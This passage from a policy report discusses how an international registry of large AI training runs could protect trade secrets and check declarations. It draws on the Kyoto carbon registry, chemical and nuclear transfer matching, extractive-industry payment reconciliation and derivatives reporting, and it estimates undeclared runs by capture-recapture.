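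A treaty could give companies a way to claim compensation if the registry leaks their secrets. The international aircraft registry has a supervisor with legal immunity, but the company that runs the registry is liable for its errors and must carry insurance. An AI registry could also have an insured operator and a panel to hear companies' claims. Insurance might cover the leak of a training run's start date, but probably not the full value of a stolen frontier model.

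### Keeping the fields apart

The OPCW's annex tells staff to store information, as far as possible, in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. An AI registry could do this in three steps:

1. The registry gives each run a random number.
2. One database stores the number with the run's size and dates, and another stores it with the developer's name.
3. Two employees from different offices must approve any request to combine the two.

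If a registry splits each declaration across separate databases, a hacker who breaks into one gets only part of each declaration. This works well for thousands of chemical plants, but less well for training runs of 10^26 FLOP, because so few companies can carry them out that a rival could often guess the developer from the size and date alone. Separate storage is more useful at low reporting thresholds, which cover more developers.

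### Inspecting records on the company's premises

The registry could also leave the most sensitive records with the developer. The OPCW's annex allows a plant to keep photographs and plans locked up on site for inspectors to use there. The IAEA's standard terms similarly let a state show sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as the information remains available for further checks.

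The developer would keep a training run's logs and code on a computer without an internet connection. Inspectors would read the files there, repeat the FLOP calculation and leave with only the result. The inspectors might still remember a useful method, and the developer could change the files before the inspection. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information.

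### Fixing a record without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment makes later changes to a record detectable. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint (64 characters for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to reconstruct a file from its fingerprint.

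Suppose a developer plans a run for 1 February 2028 and writes this record:

29,000 H100s; 100 days; 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer adds a long random number to its record, calculates the fingerprint of the whole text and sends only the fingerprint to the agency on 20 January. The agency stores it with the date. When inspectors visit in June, the developer shows them the record and the random number. The inspectors repeat the calculation, and if the fingerprints match, they know that the developer has not changed the record since January.

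The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival who knew the format and considered 180 possible sizes, 365 start dates and 100 chip counts would have about 6.6 million combinations to try, and a laptop could calculate all their fingerprints within seconds. Adding a 256-bit random number creates too many possibilities to try.

The developer can also send a fingerprint of its training log every week. Inspectors could then choose a week at random and check that week's log without seeing the others.

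A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the record was true. If the developer planned a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP but wrote 1.0 × 10^26 in January, the false record would still match in June. To detect the error, inspectors would have to compare the record with chip counts, power readings or a cloud company's bills. Fingerprints also can't reveal a run if the developer never sent one for it. And a developer could claim to have lost the record or the random number, so the treaty should treat failing to produce either one as a failure to report.

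### A minimum filing

A notice that protected trade secrets could contain:

- the developer's legal name, a contact person and the state responsible for it;
- the run's number, which cloud companies and host states would use in their own reports;
- a size range, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP;
- the months in which the run should start and end;
- a fingerprint of the full record, and the place where the developer keeps it.

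Each developer would file a short notice with the registry and keep the full record, which would contain the exact FLOP estimate, dates, sites and chips. It would also keep its code, data and weights. The notice would resemble the one a government could file when it withholds details on security grounds, except that every developer would use it and could later have to produce the full record.

| Purpose of the registry | Would the minimum filing be enough? |
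|---|---|
| Counting declared runs and knowing whom to contact | Yes |
| Linking rented sites in several countries | Yes, if everyone uses the run's number |
| Measuring growth in training compute | Only roughly: 18 runs in the range above could total 1.8 to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Checking a FLOP estimate before the run starts | No, unless inspectors see the full record in time |
| Accounting for a data centre's computing time | No, inspectors would need the sites and chip records |
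| Finding dangerous training data or methods | No |
| Approving runs or enforcing a cap | No, the agency would need exact figures and perhaps the code |

The treaty should define when the agency can demand the full record. The agency could inspect a random fifth of declared runs (four in a year with 20), plus any run whose notice conflicts with other evidence. Random selection would make the checks routine, so developers would have less reason to contest them.

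## What does the Kyoto Protocol's linked registry system show?

A run number is useful only if it is unique to one run and every country uses it in the same way. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, needed similar bookkeeping on a much larger scale. By 2010, a central computer system linked 38 registries and automatically checked their entries. The United States never ratified the protocol, and China had no emission limit under it, so neither ran a national registry in the system.

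### Carbon units and the registries that held them

Each country with a target received an emission allowance for 2008 to 2012, counted in units of one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another gas. A country that emitted less than its allowance could sell its spare units to one that emitted more. Each unit was a database entry with a serial number that showed its type and the country that had issued it.

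Governments ran national registries, which worked much like online banks. A power company could open an account and hold units in its own name, according to *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2025) by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). The convention's secretariat ran a separate registry for the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which gave credits to projects that cut emissions in developing countries. This registry issued the credits and forwarded them to national registries.

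The secretariat also ran the international transaction log. The log held no units, but every message between registries passed through it, and it checked proposed transactions against the protocol's rules. The European Union used the same registries for its own carbon market, and the European Commission ran a second log that applied the EU's extra rules.

### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a Swiss company sells 10,000 units to a Japanese one. UNFCCC's *Checks to be performed by the international transaction log* (2005) sets out the original procedure, though engineers later revised the sequence of messages:

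1. The seller asks the Swiss registry to make the transfer. The registry sends the log a proposal with the serial numbers of the units and both account numbers.
2. The log confirms that the message comes from the Swiss registry and is complete and correctly formatted. It then checks the transfer against the protocol's rules.
3. If the proposal passes, the log forwards it to the Japanese registry, which can accept or refuse it. Once the Japanese registry accepts and credits the buyer, the Swiss registry can no longer back out.
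4. The Swiss registry deducts the units from the seller's account and confirms this to the log, which updates its own records.

If the proposal fails, the log returns an error code that identifies the failed check, and the Swiss registry must stop the transfer, as UNFCCC's *International Transaction Log* explains. The log also cancels any transaction the registries have not finished within 24 hours.

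A registry could ignore a rejection and record the transfer anyway, but its records would then disagree with the log's. To find such differences, the system regularly compared the two sets of records, starting with total holdings, then serial numbers, and finally the history of each transaction to find which set was wrong. It also had to compare serial numbers periodically even when the totals matched, because two errors can cancel out. The log blocked all further transactions in the disputed units until somebody corrected the records.

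In this hybrid arrangement, the company decided on the transfer and the government's registry sent the message. The average transaction took 1.1 seconds in the year to September 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025). A national registry therefore need not delay a filing if software checks it.

### The checks on units and countries

Some checks prevented double counting. New units needed unused serial numbers. A registry could transfer only units that it held, and only if they were not part of another transaction and no country had already cancelled them or used them to meet its target. Both countries in a transfer also normally had to meet six eligibility criteria for emissions trading, and the log checked their current status in a database of official decisions.

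The seller's country also had to keep a reserve so that it did not sell units it would need later. The reserve was 90% of the country's allowance or five times its latest annual emissions, whichever was lower. Suppose a country had an allowance of 500 million units and emitted 80 million tonnes in the latest year. Its reserve would be 400 million units, because five times its emissions (400 million) is lower than 90% of its allowance (450 million). If its registry held 410 million units and a company tried to send 15 million abroad, the log would reject the transfer because only 395 million would remain.

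### What the log caught

Registries completed 400,337 transactions in the year to October 2010, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2010). That total counts each transfer between national registries twice, so there were about 318,500 separate transactions. The log cost roughly €3 million a year to run and had a planned staff of seven, plus contractors.

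Most rejections had technical causes. Limitations in the message system caused 60% of them, and another 18% occurred because a registry proposed transactions while not fully operational. Poor coordination with the reconciliation process caused 10%, and faulty registry software 8%. Six registries accounted for 90% of the discrepancies. From March 2011 the log rejected about 1% of proposals, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2011). By the year to September 2025, traffic had fallen to 5,105 transactions. The log found no inconsistencies that year and rejected nothing.

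These figures show that the software worked, but they are poor evidence of how often countries tried to break the rules. A country that knew the log would reject an illegal transfer had little reason to propose one.

Because the log recorded every transaction, the secretariat could also use it to check the reports that governments filed each year on their units. In 2010, three of 34 reports did not match the log at first, and in 2011 four of 38 did not. About one report in ten was therefore wrong, even though each government only had to summarise its own registry. The countries corrected all seven reports, although those that made the mistakes in 2010 never explained them.

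### Thefts from national registries

Early in 2010, criminals sent phishing messages to users of national registries. The resulting transactions were potentially fraudulent, and the log's administrator disconnected the affected registries. That February, a technical board that approved changes to the system received a proposal for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The board rejected it, according to UNFCCC.

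More serious thefts followed. In November 2010, thieves took allowances worth €24 million from the account of Holcim, a Swiss cement maker, in the Romanian registry, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Carbon Feed News (2011). In January 2011, they attacked the Austrian registry and then took 475,000 allowances from the Czech one. Those allowances, worth about €7 million, passed through Poland, Estonia and Liechtenstein before they disappeared, Mongabay (2011) reports.

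The European Commission suspended most transactions in all the EU's registries on 19 January. By then thieves might have taken up to two million allowances, worth about €28 million, according to EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits*. Austria located almost half a million of its missing allowances and expected to recover them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IEEE Spectrum's *Security Breach Closes European Emissions Trading Systems*.

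The thieves had posed as companies with accounts, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 market suspended following online attacks* (2011). A transfer ordered with a stolen password can pass every check in the log, because the request comes from a genuine registry and concerns genuine units. Part of this weakness was acknowledged in the 2005 design. The log did not record account numbers and could not check whether a registry had entered the intended account.

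Member states unanimously supported the suspension and agreed on minimum security requirements for reopening, according to IISD (2011), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. The Commission reviewed the registries' security reports, according to its *Update on transitional measure* (2011), and trading had fully resumed by March. Progress was slower in the wider Kyoto system, where the secretariat was still publishing options for security controls in national registries in May 2014, according to IISD's *UNFCCC Note Discusses Options for Security Controls in Emissions Trading Systems* (2014).

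An AI registry would be less of a target for this kind of theft because run numbers can't be sold. But an intruder with a developer's password could read that developer's filings or submit a false one, and an international log would accept the false filing if it was correctly formatted.

### One platform for Europe

The EU moved its national registries onto a single platform in 2012. Member states had announced the plan in March 2009, before the thefts strengthened the case for it. Each country kept its own administrator and accounts, and the log's administrator designed tests to confirm that the 29 registries involved would still work as distinct national registries.

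Countries could therefore share software and security without giving up legal control of their entries. That would suit an AI registry, since most members would have few or no runs to declare and little reason to build their own systems. But a flaw in the shared platform would affect all of them at once.

### Registries under the Paris Agreement

The secretariat scheduled the Kyoto log to close on 31 March 2026. It warned that without software changes, national registries would probably be unable to process most transactions after that date, because they would have no log to validate them. An AI treaty should let national authorities keep accepting declarations while the central system is down.

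Article 6 of the 2015 Paris Agreement replaced Kyoto trading with a looser arrangement. Under rules agreed in 2021 and 2024, a country that trades emission reductions can use its own registry, share one or use an international registry that the secretariat provides. The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism, the successor to the CDM, has a separate central registry.

Under the Paris Agreement, countries can transfer emission reductions to each other without advance approval from an international log. They report each year's transactions by 15 April of the following year, and the secretariat compares the reports. If one country reports sending 100,000 tonnes of reductions and the other reports receiving 90,000, the secretariat flags the difference. A transfer on 10 January 2026 might not appear in a report until April 2027. A 100-day training run that started on the same day would have ended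 about a year before that report, so an AI registry should make its checks in advance, as Kyoto's system does.

### The same design for training runs

The Canadian developer that rents computers in Norway, Sweden and Finland could first send its notice to the Canadian registry. The registry would issue a number, such as CA-2028-014, and pass the entry to an international log. The log would check the entry within seconds and send the three host states a request to confirm the sites on their territory, which they could do using the cloud companies' reports of rented capacity.

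| Kyoto check | Version for training runs | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| A new unit needs an unused serial number | A new run needs an unused number | Two runs under one number |
| Only the CDM registry can issue CDM credits | Only the state listed for a developer can issue its run numbers | Britain and the United States both declaring a run by DeepMind |
| A country can't issue more units than its allowance | The FLOP reported so far can't exceed the declared size | A run that has grown |
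| Both registries must record a transfer | Every host state must confirm its site | A site with no matching entry |
| National records must match the log | National lists of runs must match the log | An entry that somebody later deleted or changed |

The log would need only the developer's name, the run's number, its size range, the months it ran and the host states. The minimum filing that protects trade secrets already includes almost all of this, so automatic checks would require developers to disclose little more.

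The design would need a different rule for failed checks. When the Kyoto log rejected a transfer, the units stayed where they were. If an AI log rejected a declaration, the run could still go ahead, and the international body would have no record of it. The log should keep a faulty entry, mark it as incomplete and send the national authority a list of corrections. The same applies if Finland does not reply. Cancelling the entry after 24 hours would punish the developer for an official's delay and hide a run that Canada had honestly declared.

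Host states would also need a deadline for confirming runs, such as two working days, because a host such as Finland gains little from confirming a Canadian company's run. In a carbon trade, by contrast, the buyer wants its registry to confirm the transfer because it has paid for the units.

The log could enforce only rules that states had agreed on in detail. Countries disagreed for years about how some of them should carry unused units into Kyoto's second period, which began in 2013, so the UNFCCC had still not been able to issue final technical standards by late 2025. If states similarly disagreed about whether refining a model counts as part of its original training run, programmers would be unable to write the check for that rule.

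### Runs that never enter the log

The Kyoto log could control units because they existed only as registry entries. If two companies agreed on a sale but no registry recorded it, the buyer had nothing that its government could use towards its target. Disconnecting a country therefore had consequences. Russia's registry completed no transactions in the year to October 2010 and resumed live operation on 21 October, after Russia paid its overdue fees for the log. If an AI agency disconnected a national registry, however, that country's developers could go on training, and the agency would no longer receive reports of their runs.

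A training run is more like the emissions themselves. A power station emits carbon dioxide whether or not anyone reports it, and the log could not measure those emissions. Countries calculated their emissions in yearly inventories, expert teams reviewed the inventories, and a compliance committee could adjust the results. The log then used the official figures. If a country had understated its emissions by five million tonnes and the reviewers had missed it, the country could have exceeded its target even though every transaction passed the log's checks.

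An AI log would have the same weakness. If a developer trained a model on 29,000 undeclared chips, the log would have neither a number nor a host-state entry for the run, so it would show no inconsistency.

A treaty that capped training could create something closer to a carbon unit, such as a permit for a certain number of FLOP. The log could then stop a government from issuing too many permits and a developer from using the same one twice. But chips work without a permit, so the log still could not detect a developer that trained without one.

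## Would reports from both companies and states catch more errors?

Under dual-channel reporting, the developer and its home state both report each run, so a run that one leaves out may still appear in the other's report. The Kyoto log mostly compared two copies of one entry. Dual-channel reporting improves on that only if the state has its own information about the run.

### How the registry would match two reports

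The registry would first pair the reports that concern the same run, using the run's number. It would then compare what they contain. The developer would take its figures from its plans and computer logs, and the state would take its own from other records:

| Field | State's source | Difference the registry could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company register | None, after linking subsidiaries to their parent |
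| Sites | Building permits, cloud companies' reports | None |
| Number of chips | Import records, cloud companies' reports | 5% |
| Dates | Power use at the site | One week |
| Total FLOP | Chips, hours and typical share of peak speed | A factor of two, unless only one figure is above the reporting threshold |

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the registry would accept both reports if the developer reported 1.5 × 10^26 and the state 2.5 × 10^26, since honest estimates can differ that much. If the developer reported 1.2 × 10^26 and the state 0.8 × 10^26, the registry would ask about the difference, because only the developer's figure is above the threshold.

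If one report is missing, whoever failed to file it should explain first. If the figures differ, both sides should show how they calculated them. The agency should not reveal either figure until it has both explanations, because otherwise one side could adopt the other's number.

### Shipments of nuclear material

When one nuclear plant sends uranium to another, the IAEA receives a report of the shipment and a report of its arrival. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of transfer reports at about 500,000 a year. The IAEA's software could match about 95% of domestic transfers but only 25% of those between countries. IAEA staff then tried to match the rest by hand, so the final rates were higher.

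Some mismatches arise because the two plants use different names for the same batch or different codes for the same material. Others arise because countries with nuclear weapons report voluntarily, so the sender may report a transfer that the receiver does not. In one exercise at the workshop behind the study, a ship broke down and returned to port after the exporting country had reported the shipment. The report was accurate when sent, but no arrival report would ever match it.

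Gilligan and colleagues advise governments to settle open cases quickly, because some could otherwise stay open for years or decades. They also recommend one permanent email address for questions about transfers, so queries still reach someone after an official changes jobs.

A plant that receives uranium must first report the sender's weights, then correct them if its own measurements differ. This makes the two plants' reports easier to match, but only the correction is evidence of how much uranium arrived. An AI registry should have both sides use the same run number, but each should calculate its own FLOP figure.

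### Trade in chemicals

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state declares its total yearly trade in certain chemicals with every other country, and the OPCW compares the exporters' totals with the importers'. According to the OPCW, states declared 807 transfers above the reporting thresholds for 2023, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives a similar share for 2019, 581 of 817 (71%). Despite years of comparison, the declarations did not agree much more often in 2023 than in 2019.

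These are not differences of a few kilograms. The OPCW counts a discrepancy only if the gap exceeds the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for the mass-produced chemicals in Schedule 3. But the causes are often innocent. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists several:

- An official writes litres instead of kilograms, or reads "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because the comma marks a decimal in that country.
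- A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two states declare it in different years.
- One state counts the full weight of a mixture and the other only the listed chemical in it.
- The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through.

National thresholds can also cause a mismatch when nobody has made an arithmetic mistake. In one of the OPCW's examples, a state collects reports only from companies that each export more than a tonne. It declares 1.2 tonnes and misses several smaller exporters, while the importing state declares 2.6 tonnes. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) reports that differences in national rules and data collection were the most common causes of the discrepancies the OPCW reviewed for 2015.

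The OPCW writes to the states concerned, which can correct their declarations or explain the difference. A state can also reply that it has checked its figures and found no error. If both states give that reply, the OPCW still doesn't know which figure is right.

Reports match much more often for the most dangerous chemicals, those in Schedule 1. Both the sending and receiving states reported 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023. Each must notify the OPCW of every transfer, normally 30 days in advance. The small number of shipments and the tight controls on them also help. Still, a registry of large training runs would resemble this system more than the yearly totals, provided that companies and states reported each run separately and used the same threshold.

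### Payments by oil and mining companies

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which more than 50 countries have joined, is the closest precedent for checking company reports against government reports. Oil, gas and mining companies report the taxes and royalties they pay, and government offices report what they receive. An independent accountant compares the two and asks for receipts if the gap exceeds an agreed margin.

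Suppose a mining company reports paying $10 million and the ministry reports receiving $9.2 million. The accountant might find that no money is missing, because the treasury recorded a December payment of $500,000 in January and the company included $300,000 it paid to a provincial office.

The quality of these national reviews varies, but many end with unexplained differences of less than 1% of revenue. A close match is evidence that both sides recorded the same payments, but not that the company paid what it owed. A bribe that neither side recorded would not appear. In some countries, a state-owned oil company pays taxes and also collects revenue for the government, so officials can influence both accounts.

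The comparison also takes time and money. Countries hire accountants for each round, and the figures may be up to two years old when they are published. The EITI's rules let its board excuse a country from full reconciliation if the country routinely publishes the data and independent auditors check the accounts. Norway has used this exemption.

### Both sides of a derivatives trade

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Since reporting began in 2014 under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), both parties to a derivatives trade have generally reported it to a data repository, using a shared trade identifier. Only 40% of reported swaps matched properly, according to an early official figure that the trade publication Risk.net obtained through a freedom of information request (*Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates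 at 40%*).

The results have improved since the EU introduced a common data format and other new reporting standards in 2024. The share of reports without a partner fell from around 30% in mid-2024 to 10–12% at the end of 2025, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the 40%, because paired reports can still disagree about the price or the end date.

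Correcting the errors takes a lot of work. ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of the 228 cases. When two firms report different numbers of trades, ESMA can't tell in advance which is wrong, so regulators in two countries may have to investigate.

The EU has already dropped part of the double reporting. Since 2020, a bank that trades privately with a small non-financial company has had to report both sides of the trade. That spares the small company the work, but the regulator no longer gets a second account. American derivatives rules generally require a report from only one side. In June 2025 ESMA asked firms how to simplify the EU's rules further, either by removing duplicate reports or by adopting a broader "report once" principle. It also began a cost-benefit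 analysis and planned to publish its conclusions in 2026.

### Estimating how many runs are missing

Two lists can also help estimate how many runs appear on neither. Suppose companies report 40 runs in a year, states report 36, and 32 runs are on both lists. Eight runs are then only on the companies' list and four only on the states', so the lists contain 44 different runs.

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For training runs, the formula is:

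N ≈ A × B ÷ M = 40 × 36 ÷ 32 = 45

The estimated total is N = A × B / M, where A and B are the lengths of the two lists and M is the number of runs on both. The companies reported 32 of the 36 runs that states knew about, or 89%. If they reported the same share of all runs, their 40 reports imply a total of 45. The two lists together cover 44 different runs, so about one run is missing from both.

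The estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small. A standard calculation gives a range of 44 to about 47 runs, so up to about three could be missing. Failed matches also distort the result. If all four runs that appear only on the states' list were runs that companies had reported under other names, the lists would contain 40 different runs and the estimate would be 40. The agency should therefore resolve mismatches before estimating the total.

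### Why two matching lists can be wrong

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a run's presence on one list does not change its chance of being on the other. That assumption is unlikely to hold if the state helps its company hide a run.

Suppose companies and their governments agreed to hide ten runs in addition to the 45, making the true total 55. The two lists wouldn't change, so the estimate would still be 45, as it would if they had hidden 100 runs instead of ten. Independent lists of 40 and 36 runs, drawn from a total of 55, should have only about 26 in common. These lists have 32 in common because the same runs are missing from both.

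The same error can occur when everyone reports honestly. A company and its government can both easily identify a very large run as reportable, but both may overlook a smaller one near the threshold. A national authority may also copy the company's filing. If all 36 runs on the states' list came from companies' reports, the formula would give a total of 40 runs with none missing, however many had actually been missed.

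The estimate can also be too high. If governments reported mainly military runs and companies mainly commercial ones, the overlap would be small. With only 20 runs in common, the formula would give a total of 72, even though the two lists together contained 56 different runs and might be complete.

### When a second report is worth the cost

| Situation | What the lists would show | What a second report adds |
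|---|---|---|
| The developer makes an honest mistake | Two different figures | A correction, if the state has its own data |
| The developer hides a run from its government | An entry from the state, or nothing | Evidence, if the state's other records reveal the run |
| The government leaves out a run that the developer reports | An entry from the developer only | Evidence, if the developer can lawfully file without permission |
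| The government and the developer hide a run together | Nothing | Nothing |

Simpler checks may be enough to catch honest mistakes. Software can reject a figure in the wrong units, and the agency can ask the developer to calculate its FLOP total in two ways. A state's report is more useful for finding something the developer forgot to include, such as a rented site.

A second report is most valuable when the company and the government have different reasons to hide things. A government might leave out an embarrassing run that the company has no reason to hide, and the company's report could reveal it. A second report is less likely to help when a developer conceals a run to avoid domestic rules, because a developer that fears punishment at home is unlikely to tell the international body what it has hidden from its government. The state needs chip, power or rental records to find that run,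 whether or not the company also reports to the international body.

With the numbers above, the extra work would be modest. If an analyst needed ten working days to resolve each of the 12 unmatched entries, the total would be 120 days, or roughly half a year for one person. With 2,000 runs and the same share of mismatches, the agency would have about 545 cases and need around 25 analysts. The second report would also create another copy of sensitive data. Double reporting therefore makes more sense at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than at a much lower one.

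### Witnesses who don't answer to the state

All four precedents compare parties that each take part in a transfer or payment and normally keep their own records of it. A government does not usually take part in a company's training run. The closest equivalent to a trading partner is the cloud company, because it sells the developer computing time.

Suppose cloud companies report 20 large rentals that turn out to be reportable training runs. If 17 of them are among the 44 runs already on the lists and three are not, the lists cover 85% of rented runs. If they cover other runs equally well, the total is about 52, seven more than the first estimate. But the lists may cover a smaller share of runs in developers' own data centres, which might be easier to hide. The three new entries would be more useful than the estimate, since inspectors could investigate them.

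A cloud company provides little independent evidence if the same government controls both it and the developer. For example, a state laboratory that rents computing power from a state-owned telecoms company in its own country could arrange for neither to report the run. A foreign cloud company would be a more independent source, but a government planning a secret run could avoid renting from one.

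Employees could report a run in a state-owned data centre. The chance that someone does depends heavily on the two factors that Baker and colleagues name, how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. If 300 people know about a hidden run and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. If only 20 know, the chance falls to about 10%. If 300 know but prison sentences reduce each person's chance of reporting to 0.05%, it is 14%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government that arrested one whistleblower could silence many others.

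A rival government has a stronger motive to look for a hidden run, and it doesn't need permission from the developer's government. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports separate verification by the United States and China. If the United States found an undeclared Chinese run, or China found an American one, the discovery wouldn't depend on reports from the company or its government. But the accusing country might exaggerate or refuse to reveal how it knew, so the agency would still need chip records or an inspection to confirm the claim.
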